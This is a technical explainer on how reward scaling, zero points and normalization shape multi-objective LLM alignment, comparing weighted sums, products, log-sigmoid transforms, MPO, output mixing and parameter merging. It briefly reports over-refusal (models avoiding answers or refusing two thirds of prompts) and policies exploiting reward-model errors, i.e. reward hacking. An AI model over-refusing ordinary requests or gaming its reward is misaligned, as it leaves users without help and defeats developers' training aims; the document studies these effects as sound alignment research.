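When a system picks the response with the highest weighted total, multiplying each reward by a positive constant aᵢ never puts a response out of reach. A response wins under weights vᵢ after the rescaling exactly when it would have won under weights proportional to aᵢvᵢ before. Every set of nonnegative weights after the rescaling therefore has one counterpart before it. Karmakar and colleagues make this point about their own normalization method, which doesn't change the trade-offs that users can reach, only the weights that reach them.

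Rescaling can't make a response selectable if no weights selected it before, either. The earlier example of such a response had scores of (2, 2.25). Tripling helpfulness changes them to (6, 2.25), and still no weights select it. According to *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights if the set of achievable outcomes, extended to include everything worse than them, is convex, meaning that it has no dents. Rescaling a reward stretches one axis of this set, which neither creates nor removes dents.

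This needs a qualification when there is a KL penalty. Suppose a developer keeps β at 1 and trains one policy for each set of weights that sums to one. After helpfulness is tripled, each policy is the one the original rewards would produce with the new weights rescaled to sum to one and β equal to 1/(3w₁ + w₂). This equivalent β runs from 1 when helpfulness has no weight down to 1/3 when it has all the weight. In the running example, the only policy that appears both before and after the tripling is the one that ignores helpfulness. To recover the other original policies, the developer has to adjust β along with the weights.

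### Why an even sweep becomes uneven

Developers often explore trade-offs by trying evenly spaced weights. Rescaling affects what they find, because it changes how much of the weight range leads to each response. These are the ranges of the helpfulness weight that select C, B and A:

| Change | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Helpfulness tripled | 0 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 1 |
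| Harmlessness tripled | 0 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 1 |
| Helpfulness multiplied by 100 | 0 to 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.020 | 0.020 to 1 |

In the last case, a developer who tries helpfulness weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets C at zero and A at the other ten settings. The developer might wrongly conclude that no compromise between A and C exists, even though a weight of 0.01, for example, would select B.

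Karmakar and colleagues say that evenly spaced weight vectors cover the Pareto front evenly only if the scores have been normalized. Normalization removes the unevenness caused by different units, but it doesn't guarantee even coverage, because the shape of the front also matters. Their experiments can't settle the question, since they tried only seven weight vectors and say a proper test would need more.

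Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, work out how fast the outcome moves along the front as the weight changes. For two rewards, one prompt and a KL penalty, the speed at weight w is

v(w) = (1/β) · √((1 − w)² + w²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

where Var is the variance of the difference between the two rewards over the responses of the best policy at that weight. An even sweep gives evenly spaced outcomes only if this speed is constant, and it generally isn't. In the running example at β = 1, the speed is about 3.5 at equal weights and 2.6 at either end, so an even sweep is uneven before any rescaling. Tripling helpfulness makes it much more uneven. Measured in the new units, the speed is about 12.8 when helpfulness has no weight and 1.1 when it has all the weight. Most of the movement now happens at low helpfulness weights, and the developer would need to try more weights there.

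Jiang and colleagues propose estimating the speed from the policies trained so far, then choosing weights that space the outcomes evenly. They tested this on a small language model that summarizes Reddit posts, with one reward for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the facts. The standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring outcomes was 65% of the average gap with evenly spaced weights and 30% with the adjusted weights. The evaluation used batches of only 64 prompts, so the exact figures are noisy, but the difference is large compared with the variation between batches.

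Evenly spaced weights can also produce a redundant policy. Kim and colleagues combined two reward models, one called "better" and one called "safe", and compared responses to a question about whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The response at weights of (0.5, 0.5) was nearly identical to the one at (0, 1), where only safety counted. At about (0.70, 0.30), the response differed clearly from those at both extremes. A safety reward with a larger scale would produce this pattern, but the outcome along the front could also change little between (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) for other reasons. A developer can test the first explanation by comparing the spreads of the two rewards on the same responses.

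## When does adding a constant to a reward change the result?

Adding a constant to every score from one reward model doesn't change the result if a system combines scores with a weighted sum and compares responses to the same prompt, because the constant cancels. It can change the result under many of the other rules developers use to combine scores.

### Comparisons across prompts

In a linear sum, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as it does in reward models trained on comparisons, without changing the result. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that one could change the mean reward of any prompt arbitrarily without changing its optimal policy. But the paper also uses the level of a prompt's rewards to tell easy prompts from difficult ones, which requires assuming that all prompts have the same reward range.

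The same problem arises when a developer keeps the highest-scoring answers from many prompts as training data, because adding a constant to the rewards for one prompt can change which answers the developer keeps. Some training methods use the highest average reward that a policy could achieve. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a different constant for each prompt changes this number by the average constant, but doesn't change any predicted preference. A method that favours reward models with a high achievable reward must therefore fix the level of the rewards first.

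### The lowest score and the product

Developers often replace the sum because a sum lets a high score on one quality offset a very low score on another. *FACES* (2026), which trains models for emotional support conversations, tested this on scored candidate responses. Of the responses that a linear sum ranked in the top quarter, 2.4% were in the bottom quarter for strategy or outcome, two of the qualities scored. There were no such responses in the top quarter under a geometric mean or either of two other non-linear rules.

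One such rule picks the response whose lowest score is highest. Another multiplies the scores, which gives the same ranking as an unweighted geometric mean. Here is what each does in the running example, where the helpfulness and harmlessness scores are (4, 0) for A, (3, 2) for B and (1, 3) for C:

| Response | Lowest score | Lowest score, 5 added to harmlessness | Product | Product, 10 added to harmlessness |
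|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | **4** | 0 | **40** |
| B | **2** | 3 | **6** | 36 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Both rules pick B before the shift and A after it. With 5 added, harmlessness is never the lowest score, so it no longer affects the first rule. It still affects the product, but moving from A to B now raises harmlessness by only 20%, from 10 to 12, while cutting helpfulness by 25%.

The product does have an advantage over the sum. Tripling the helpfulness scores triples every product, so B still wins. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the product partly because developers don't have to tune the relative scales of the rewards. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give the general result for combining rewards from several groups of people, which involves the same algebra. Within a standard family of welfare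 functions, only the sum is unaffected when each reward is shifted by its own constant, and only the product is unaffected when each is rescaled by its own factor. Switching from the sum to the product therefore stops the result from depending on each reward's arbitrary scale but makes it depend on each reward's arbitrary zero.

A reward model trained on comparisons can have a different zero point on every prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met this problem when combining several reward models for the same quality. They call the minimum and the median of the scores "meaningless" if the models have different constants for a prompt. They added a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero. Zero then roughly represents the typical level of that quality among the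 responses annotators compared. The zeros for two different qualities could still mean different things, because annotators may have compared good responses for one and poor responses for the other.

### The log-sigmoid-centered transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a non-linear rule in which the zero has an explicit meaning. They call a response good on some quality if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. The transformed score is its logarithm:

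u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

The logarithm comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(u/β). If u is the log-probability of being good, then at β = 1 this factor is the probability of being good. The policy then produces the responses the original model would give if we kept only the good ones.

Without the reference response, the transformation would depend on the arbitrary prompt constant. If two responses have scores of 1 and 0, their log-sigmoids differ by 0.38. Adding 5 to both scores reduces that difference to 0.004, and training would hardly distinguish them. Subtracting r_ref removes the constant because the reference response's score contains it too.

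To combine several qualities, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues add the transformed scores. A sum of log-probabilities is the log of a product, so the total is the log-probability that the response is good on every quality, provided the judgements are independent given the prompt and response. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across responses.

Their worked example has two responses. Annotators prefer the balanced one to the reference with probability 0.9 on both qualities, and the lopsided one with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw score gaps are log-odds, so we can compare the sums by multiplying the odds:

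- Balanced: 9 × 9 = 81
- Lopsided: (0.45/0.55) × 99 = 81

The two responses have equal raw sums. The probability of being good on both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the other, so at β = 1 the transformed sum favours the balanced response by about 1.8 to 1.

The trade-off rate is no longer constant. The slope of log σ(r − r_ref) is one minus the probability of being good, so a quality counts for less as a response improves on it. For the lopsided response, the slopes are 0.55 and 0.01, so a small gain on the weak quality counts 55 times as much as an equal gain on the strong one.

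Wang, Nagpal and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights, and say that the reference values play a similar role. The running example shows how. The table gives each response's probability of being good on both qualities, for three choices of reference scores:

| Reference (helpfulness, harmlessness) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 0.09 | **0.25** | 0.09 |
| (3, −3) | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.12 |
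| (0, 5) | 0.01 | 0.05 | **0.09** |

When the harmlessness reference is very low, all three responses are almost certainly harmless enough, so helpfulness determines the choice, whereas harmlessness determines it when the reference is very high. Changing the references can therefore make any of the three responses the top choice, just as changing the weights could in the linear sum.

The transformation removes the effect of shifts but not of rescaling. Well below the reference, the transformed score rises by about one point for each point of the original, so tripling a reward model's scores still triples its influence there. The probabilities are also correct only if the scores are in Bradley-Terry units, and a reward model trained on majority votes may exaggerate them.

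### Evidence on the transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained one small reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then used both to train a language model with a range of KL penalties. They compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw scores, trying helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the best. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the original model. The gap was widest far from the original model, where the language model trained on raw scores had begun to exploit errors in the reward models.

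The transformed sum also did better when the trained model stayed close to the original, and when the method was to pick the best of several finished responses. There is little exploitation in those cases, so the authors attribute the gain to the rule's preference for responses that are good on both qualities. That seems right, but the experiment also defined success as being good on both, which is close to what the transformed sum maximizes. The result shows that the rule achieves its aim, but a user who would accept a large loss of harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness might still prefer the weighted sum.

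They also tested the two steps separately, on helpfulness alone. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the formula for the best policy predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than using raw scores. Subtracting the reference score therefore mattered only when the log-sigmoid was also applied.

Later researchers have questioned the shape of the curve more than the need for a reference. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with one reward and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. This win rate was 0.1% with raw scores, 47.6% with the log-sigmoid-centered transformation and 70.8% with their own.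 So the earlier transformation prevented a collapse but left the model slightly worse than before training. Among the sigmoid-like curves they tried, versions with a reference consistently beat versions without one.

Fu and colleagues did not test combinations of rewards. If we dropped the logarithm and added the probabilities themselves, the sum would be the expected number of qualities on which a response beats the reference. The balanced response above would still win, by 1.8 to 1.44. But a terrible score on one quality could lower the sum by at most one point, whereas with the logarithm it can lower the sum without limit.

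### Does the MPO operator remove differences of scale?

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, take the zero from the reference policy instead of a reference response. They want to maximize the lowest of several average rewards, minus a KL penalty, and they note that a reward lying below all the others would largely determine the result. So they first apply this operator to each reward:

P(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log E[ exp( r(x, y′)/β ) ]

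E averages over responses y′ from the reference policy. The subtracted term is β log Z(x) from the formula for the best policy, so P(r) equals β log(π_r/π_ref), where π_r is the best policy for r alone. A response therefore has a normalized score of zero if training on r alone would leave its probability unchanged.

For any two rewards and any prompt, some response has a normalized score on one reward that lies within the range of the other's normalized scores. This is because exp(P(r)/β), where P(r) is the normalized reward, always averages 1 over the reference policy, so no normalized reward can lie entirely above or below another. Normalizing a reward twice also gives the same result as normalizing it once, since the log of that average is already zero.

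The operator subtracts the same term from every response to a prompt, so the gaps between responses don't change. If a developer triples a reward, its normalized gaps triple too. The operator puts an upper limit on normalized scores, because no response can have a probability above 1, but it sets no lower limit. The paper describes the operator as projecting rewards onto a shared scale, but neither proposition shows that points on different rewards are comparable.

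We can check this in the running example. The table gives the policy that maximizes the lower of the two average rewards, minus the KL penalty, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities. Each cell lists the probabilities of A, B and C.

| Change | Raw rewards | Rewards after the operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13%, 41%, 46% | 27%, 45%, 27% |
| 5 added to harmlessness | 71%, 26%, 4% | 27%, 45%, 27% |
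| Helpfulness tripled | 4%, 26%, 71% | 45%, 47%, 8% |

The operator removes the effect of the shift but not the effect of tripling helpfulness, which raises the probability of A from 27% to 45%. On raw rewards, tripling helpfulness instead makes A less likely, because harmlessness is then always the lower reward and the policy optimizes only harmlessness.

When the weights are fixed, the operator has no effect because the terms it subtracts cancel. The best policy is then proportional to the product of the single-reward policies, each raised to the power of its weight. Wang, Gui and colleagues use this result to combine trained policies without more reinforcement learning.

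Their main experiment combined helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the reference model, and the table gives the lowest of the three win rates:

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Reward Soups (averages the parameters of single-reward models) | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF (reinforcement learning on the lowest reward) | 44.6% | 46.1% |

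MPO has the best minimum in both columns, though at β = 0.1 it still loses to the reference model on helpfulness. These results don't isolate the effect of the operator, because MaxMin-RLHF used different reward models, standardized scores and a different training method, and Reward Soups used equal weights while MPO learned its weights.

The learned weights also don't measure how important each objective is. At β = 0.1, the weight on the humour policy fell to almost zero. The authors attribute this to the harmlessness policy already scoring well on humour, which made a separate humour policy unnecessary.

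### Utility functions with thresholds

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) borrow the economic idea that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. They set a threshold τ for an acceptable score. If the original score r is below τ, the transformed score is b(r − τ), where b sets how steep the penalty is. Above τ, the transformed score follows a curve that flattens at a rate set by γ. When γ = 1, the curve is log(r − τ + 1).

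The settings b = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 came from a grid search. The transformation applies only to the harmlessness reward, and the helpfulness reward is added unchanged. In the running example, these settings give totals of 4 for A, 4.10 for B and 2.39 for C, so B wins narrowly. Adding 5 to every harmlessness score while leaving τ at zero changes the totals to 5.79, 5.08 and 3.20, so A wins. Raising τ to 5 would restore the original totals.

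A larger model judged a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way against one trained on the plain sum. Counting ties as half a win, the transformed version won 61% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. These results depend heavily on the settings. With b = 1, the helpfulness win rate fell to 27% because the model often avoided answering. With γ = 0, which removes the flattening, helpfulness rose from 52% to 59% and harmlessness fell from 61% to 57%.

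A fixed threshold of zero worked here but did badly in the earlier test by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues. The two studies used different curves and reward models, and a trained reward model's zero may happen to fall in a useful place. But preference comparisons don't determine where zero falls, so a developer who retrains the reward model can't assume that τ = 0 will be as strict as before. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call for better ways to choose the threshold.

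Scores from judging single responses have a more natural zero. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, ask a judge model whether a response meets each of several criteria and take the log-odds of "yes", so zero means a 50% probability of "yes". Replacing each score with 1 if it was above zero and 0 if it was below still reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75% to 31% on one dataset. Many of the errors were probably ties, which this strict measure counts as failures. Applying a sigmoid to the scores instead, which keeps the differences in confidence, gave 75%.

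### The zero point as a value judgement

In a weighted sum, a developer can ignore where zero is. In the non-linear rules, the zero or threshold affects when a quality is bad enough to dominate the decision, or good enough to stop mattering much. Developers have put it in very different places:

- *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) scores essential requirements from 0 to 1 and multiplies the reward by their smoothed geometric mean, so a response that fails one of them gets little credit for anything else.
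- *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks recommendations, sets zero at the lowest score in each group of candidates and adds a small floor before taking a geometric mean. A candidate can therefore score near zero just because the others are better.
- Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the harmlessness reference when they trained on harmlessness alone. When they combined the two rewards to choose among finished responses, they used the original model's median for both.

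If the reference is a refusal, few substantive answers to a risky question are safer, so harmlessness keeps most of its influence. If the reference is the median response, half of the original model's responses already meet that standard, and further gains in their harmlessness count for less. The authors chose matching medians because equal weights had worked best for the raw sum. This is a reasonable way to tune a system, but it also sets how much harm is acceptable, and a user might disagree with that level.

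Economists face the same choice in bargaining problems. Zhong and colleagues describe the Nash bargaining rule, which subtracts from each party's utility what that party would get without an agreement, then multiplies the gains. If this fallback is a specific outcome scored by the same functions, shifting or rescaling those functions doesn't change the result. But someone still has to choose the fallback, and that choice can change the result. In the running example, the rule selects B if the fallback response scores (0, −1) and A if it scores (0, −7), because a more harmful fallback reduces the penalty for A's low harmlessness.

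## Does the effect depend on how the weights are applied at inference?

Rescaling a reward model immediately changes a system's answers only if the system uses that reward model at inference. Many systems don't. For example, a developer can train one language model per reward and combine the models later, or train a single model that takes the weights as input. Users of these systems still enter a weight vector, but the weights don't multiply reward scores at inference.

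| Method | What a weight multiplies | What decides how much it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring candidate responses | A reward model's scores | The spread of those scores among the candidates |
| Mixing output distributions | The log-probabilities of a model trained on one reward | The scale of the reward and the β used in training |
| Merging parameters | The parameter changes from training on one reward | How far, and in what direction, training moved the parameters |
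| Giving the weights to a trained policy | Nothing, because the weights are an input | The scale of each reward during training |

### Scoring candidates: the Swiss-Knife experiment

When a system scores candidates directly, a reward's scale changes its effective weight. Karmakar and colleagues tested how much this matters in their Swiss-Knife system. They used DPO to train three adapters (small sets of extra parameters) for a 7-billion-parameter model, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An adapter's score for a candidate is the average per-token difference between the candidate's log-probability with the adapter and without it, multiplied by 0.1, the β used in training.

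At each step, a smaller model proposes seven candidates for the next part of the response. The system standardizes each adapter's scores across the seven candidates and takes their weighted sum for each candidate. It then compares candidates in pairs in a tournament. Each match depends equally on the difference in weighted sums and the difference in fluency (how probable each candidate is under the smaller model). The system then samples a winner, with probabilities that depend on both the tournament ratings and the weighted sums.

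The experiment used seven weight vectors. Three put all the weight on one attribute, three split it between two, and one weighted all three equally. A larger language model judged the responses to 120 prompts for quality, safety and honesty, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The median spread among the seven candidates was 0.0050 for the harmlessness adapter, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. Without standardization, equal weights would therefore give the adapters 52.2%, 39.0% and 8.9% of the influence on the weighted sum. (The rounded medians give slightly different shares.) Honesty would need a weight of about 0.72 for all three to have equal influence.

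Karmakar and colleagues then repeated the experiment without normalization on half of the prompts. On those prompts, honesty was 0.246 lower and quality 0.196 lower than with normalization, while safety did not change significantly. This order is expected from the influence shares, since honesty had the smallest share and harmlessness the largest.

But the results for individual weight vectors suggest a different cause. The first three columns of scores cover all 120 prompts, and the last three cover the half used without normalization:

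| All weight on | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Quality, no norm. | Safety, no norm. | Honesty, no norm. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.799 | 0.955 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.969 | 0.388 |
| Honesty | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.649 | 0.594 | 0.969 | 0.396 |
| Harmlessness | 0.799 | 0.973 | 0.680 | 0.626 | 0.968 | 0.463 |
| (Equal weights) | 0.801 | 0.960 | 0.685 | 0.608 | 0.973 | 0.434 |

When all the weight is on honesty, the other two adapters have no influence, so differences in spread between adapters can't matter. Yet honesty still fell from 0.649 with normalization to 0.396 without it, a drop as large as the average one. So most of the damage from removing normalization probably came from losing something else that normalization does.

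Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that they removed normalization everywhere at once. Normalization puts the adapters on a common scale and also keeps their scores comparable with the tournament ratings. The two terms in the final selection were about the same size with normalization, but without it the tournament term was typically 524 times as large. Within each match, differences of thousandths of a point between adapter scores would also have little effect compared with differences in fluency. So the system was probably choosing fluent candidates whatever the weights were. That might also explain why honesty fell well below the 0.651 that the 7-billion-parameter model achieved without steering.

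The experiment also shows that the weights gave little control even with normalization. Honesty was higher with all the weight on harmlessness than with all the weight on honesty. The rank correlation between the requested weight and the achieved score was 0.21 both for quality alone and for the three qualities pooled, and neither was close to significant. Without normalization, the pooled correlation was −0.01. Karmakar and colleagues interpret this fall as a loss of steering, but each pooled correlation is based on only 21 points, too few to distinguish it from zero. The harmonic mean of the three scores varied by 0.028 across the weight vectors, compared with 0.030 for the unsteered model, which ignores the weights.

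Swiss-Knife improved the responses overall, raising the harmonic mean from 0.750 for the unsteered model to 0.797, but the weights had little effect on which qualities improved. One likely reason is that the final sampling step is very noisy at the published settings. Suppose one candidate is two standard deviations ahead of another on both the tournament rating and the weighted sum. Ignoring a small penalty for uncertainty, it is only exp(2 × (1.1 + 1.75)/8) ≈ 2 times as likely to be sampled.

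The system is also limited to the candidates the smaller model proposes. If all seven are about equally honest, standardization makes the small differences between them count for more, but it can't supply a more honest candidate. Honesty can therefore have as much influence on the score as the other objectives and still have little effect on behaviour.

### Mixing output distributions

A system can also combine the predictions of several language models, each trained on a different reward. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call their version multi-objective decoding (MOD). It raises each model's probability to the power of that model's weight and multiplies the results:

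π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂ · …

This is the same as taking a weighted sum of log-probabilities. The system no longer needs the reward models, but their scales still matter because they affected training. Suppose model i is the best policy for reward rᵢ under a KL penalty of strength βᵢ, and all the models share a reference policy. If the weights sum to one, substituting the formula for the best policy gives

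π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( Σᵢ (wᵢ/βᵢ) rᵢ(x, y) )

The effective weight on reward i is wᵢ/βᵢ. Shi and colleagues assume that every model has the same β, which makes the mixture exactly the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. If β differs between models, the mixture favours the reward whose model had the weaker penalty.

In the running example, suppose the harmlessness model had β = 1 and the helpfulness model had β = 1/3. Mixing them with equal weights then has the same effect as tripling the helpfulness scores, which raised the probability of A from 27% to 60%.

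A developer who knows each βᵢ can correct for this by choosing a common target β and raising model i's probability to the power wᵢβᵢ/β. The reference policy's exponent is whatever makes all the exponents sum to one. The mixture is then the best policy for the intended weights at penalty strength β. Shi and colleagues describe the single-model version, from an earlier method called DeRa, where an exponent of β/β′ converts a model trained at β into one trained at β′.

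Sometimes there is no known β to correct for. Shi and colleagues also mixed a coding model trained on example answers with two DPO models, one trained for safety and one on general feedback. They treat training on examples as if it maximized some hidden reward under a KL penalty. But nobody chose that reward or its β, so its scale is unknown. These were the scores on a coding test:

| Model or mixture | Weight on the coding model | Coding score |
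|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 1 | 41.7 |
| Safety model alone | 0 | 26.2 |
| General feedback model alone | 0 | 27.4 |
| Nearly equal mixture | 0.33 | 22.0 |
| Mixture | 0.57 | 35.4 |
| Mixture | 0.75 | 45.1 |

The mixture was worse at coding than any of the three models alone when the coding model had a third of the weight, but better than the coding model when that model had three quarters. A model's weight clearly isn't the share of its ability that the mixture gets. The formula above also doesn't strictly apply here, because it needs a shared reference policy and the models differed in size.

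The formula has two other limits. It describes probabilities of whole responses, but the practical method picks one token at a time. Shi and colleagues say this may reduce performance. The formula also assumes each model reached its optimum. Shi and colleagues prove that small errors in the models' log-probabilities cause only a small loss, provided the models stay close to the reference policy. But if one model's training stopped early, its probabilities may have moved less than the formula predicts, in which case its reward will count for less than its weight suggests.

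### Merging parameters

Running several models at once is expensive. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoid this by averaging the parameters of the models and running the single model that results. If each model started from parameters θ₀ and ended at θᵢ, and the coefficients λᵢ sum to one, the merged parameters are

Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ = θ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Each coefficient multiplies the change that training made to the parameters. A run with a higher learning rate, more steps or a weaker KL penalty may move the parameters further, which can give its reward more influence at the same coefficient. Rame and colleagues show that merging parameters approximates averaging the models' predictions when the models stay close together. Merging should therefore depend on β in roughly the way mixing does, but there is no general formula for the correction.

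Rame and colleagues write the merging coefficients as λ and the user's weights on the rewards as μ. They prove that if the merged models cover the Pareto front, then for every μ there is some λ that gives the best policy. The proof doesn't show that λ equals μ. A developer can set them equal anyway, or try several values of λ and keep the one that scores best on validation data.

Rame and colleagues trained models to caption images using two measures of word overlap, BLEU1 and ROUGE, as rewards, and both approaches came close to the optimum. This was a favourable case, because the two rewards were similar and the training runs used the same settings. A developer who merges models from unrelated runs has less reason to expect λ = μ to work.

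Shi and colleagues argue that the relation between μ and the best λ is complicated, and prove that sometimes no merged model is optimal. They also point out that two networks can behave identically but have very different parameters. Language models contain pairs of matrices, called queries and keys, that affect the output only through their product. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, but averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero, and the layer loses its function. Such extreme mismatches are unlikely when the models share a starting point, but the effect of a coefficient still depends on the models' parameters as well as their behavior.

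Even with a shared starting point, increasing a coefficient doesn't always increase the corresponding reward. Rame and colleagues merged two image generators, each trained on a different measure of aesthetic quality. Moving 10% or 20% of the weight from the first to the second raised the score on the first measure as well as the second.

Karmakar and colleagues included parameter merging as a comparison in their experiment, using the same three adapters. These are the results as weight moves from helpfulness to harmlessness, with none on honesty:

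| Helpfulness weight | Harmlessness weight | Quality | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.910 | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.993 | 0.686 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.408 | 0.998 | 0.483 |

The first half of the move raises safety by 0.083 and lowers quality by 0.039. The second half raises safety by only 0.005 and lowers quality by 0.267. One explanation is that harmlessness training changed the model more than helpfulness training did, but safety was also already so near its maximum that it could rise little further. The equal mixture also scored higher on honesty than the honesty adapter alone, which scored 0.598.

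The same experiment tested MOD, which did much worse: its average quality was 0.348, and it refused two thirds of the prompts. But when all the weight is on helpfulness, MOD and merging both reduce to the helpfulness adapter, so they should give similar responses. In the experiment, quality at that setting was 0.363 for MOD and 0.714 for merging. This difference probably comes from how the experiment implemented the two methods, so the results are weak evidence against MOD.

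In their own tests, Shi and colleagues found that mixing achieved 12.8% more overall reward than merging when three objectives had equal weight. Mixing also handled negative weights better. At weights of 5 and −4, the mixed model still produced readable text, while the merged model repeated a single word.

### Giving the weights to a trained policy

A developer can instead train one policy on many weight vectors and put the chosen vector in the prompt, as with the model that responds to "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Training determines what "80%" does, so if the developer later rescales or replaces the harmlessness reward model, the policy's answers stay the same until someone retrains the policy.

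The simplest way to train such a policy is to maximize the weighted sum for each vector. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, add a second goal, which is for the policy's average rewards to match the weights themselves. They call the method multi-objective control. Because raw rewards and weights have different ranges, they first normalize each reward:

R = (r − m)/(2s) + 1

Here m and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the raw scores r. A later section covers further problems with normalization during training. The training objective combines the weighted sum with a penalty that applies when the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights exceeds 0.1.

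With this normalization, a reward of 1 is average and a reward of 0 is two standard deviations below average. Matching the rewards exactly to weights of (0.7, 0.3) would therefore put the first reward 0.6 standard deviations below average and the second 1.4 below, which few users would want. The weighted sum instead favors higher rewards.

We can work out the combined effect from the update rule. Let p be the requested weight on a reward and R its current average after normalization. The coefficients on the two goals, c₁ for the weighted sum and c₂ for the match, add up to one. While the penalty applies, the reward's effective weight in training is

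c₁p − c₂(R − p) = p − c₂R

For example, if both rewards are 1 and c₂ is 0.2, requested weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.5 and 0.1, so a ratio of 7 to 3 becomes 5 to 1. As a reward rises, its effective weight falls. Without the "+ 1" in the normalization, an average reward would have R = 0, and the effective weights would equal the requested ones. So adding a constant to the rewards changes what this policy learns, though it would have no effect with a plain weighted sum.

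He and colleagues measured control with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the outcomes are in the order the weights specify and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. With two rewards and 11 weight vectors, their policy scored 1.00 on both pairs of rewards they tried. Parameter merging scored 1.00 and 0.96, so getting the order right is fairly easy with two rewards.

With three rewards, the average tau was 0.66 for their policy and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context, which converts the weights into target scores and puts those in the prompt. In a separate test with two rewards, removing the matching goal lowered tau from 0.96 to 0.56, so that goal seems to improve control. But tau measures only order, so a policy could score 1.00 even if moving the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 had almost no effect and moving it from 0.4 to 0.5 had a large one.

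He and colleagues use a simple game to show how the meaning of a weight depends on the agent's goal. The agent has 200 steps to divide between fishing and gathering wood. Each attempt succeeds half the time and earns one point, so the expected amounts of wood and fish always add up to 100. With weights of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, an agent maximizes the weighted sum by gathering only wood. To match the proportions, it has to collect about 60 wood and 40 fish. The agent trained with the new method came close to splits of this kind.

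Now suppose each piece of wood earns two points instead of one, and nobody normalizes the rewards. Under the weighted sum, the agent gathers only wood whenever wood's weight is above 1/3 instead of 1/2, so more weight settings lead it to gather wood. But an agent that aims to get 60% of its points from wood now gathers less of it, because it needs only about 43 pieces instead of 60.

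## How do normalization schemes change what equal weights mean?

With equal weights, one normalized point on any reward dimension offsets one normalized point on any other. The normalization scheme determines how many raw points that is. Most schemes have the form

normalized score = (r − m)/s

where r is the raw score, m sets the zero and s sets the unit. In a weighted sum, m cancels between responses to the same prompt, and the effective weight on reward i is wᵢ/sᵢ. The trade-off rate in raw points is therefore w₁s₂/(w₂s₁), which at equal weights is just s₂/s₁.

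In the running example, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores are (4, 0) for A, (3, 2) for B and (1, 3) for C. Equal weights select B if s₂/s₁ is between 0.5 and 2, A if it is above 2, and C if it is below 0.5. So a developer can keep the weights equal and still get any of the three responses by choosing a different source for s.

### Centering on reference responses

Centering subtracts the average score of some reference responses to the same prompt:

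r(x, y) − Σ μ(y′|x) r(x, y′)

Here the developer chooses μ, a distribution over responses. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this general form for an agent that takes actions in different states. If μ puts all its probability on one action, that action scores zero. Economists often use doing nothing or the status quo as this action, and a medical model can use standard care. If μ is uniform, the average score over all actions is zero.

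Centering doesn't change a reward's unit, so s = 1 for every reward and equal weights still trade one raw point for one raw point. If the reference is a refusal, a score of 2 means two points better than a refusal on either dimension, but two points of helpfulness may be a very different amount from two points of harmlessness. If a developer triples a reward, its centered scores triple too, as they do under the MPO operator.

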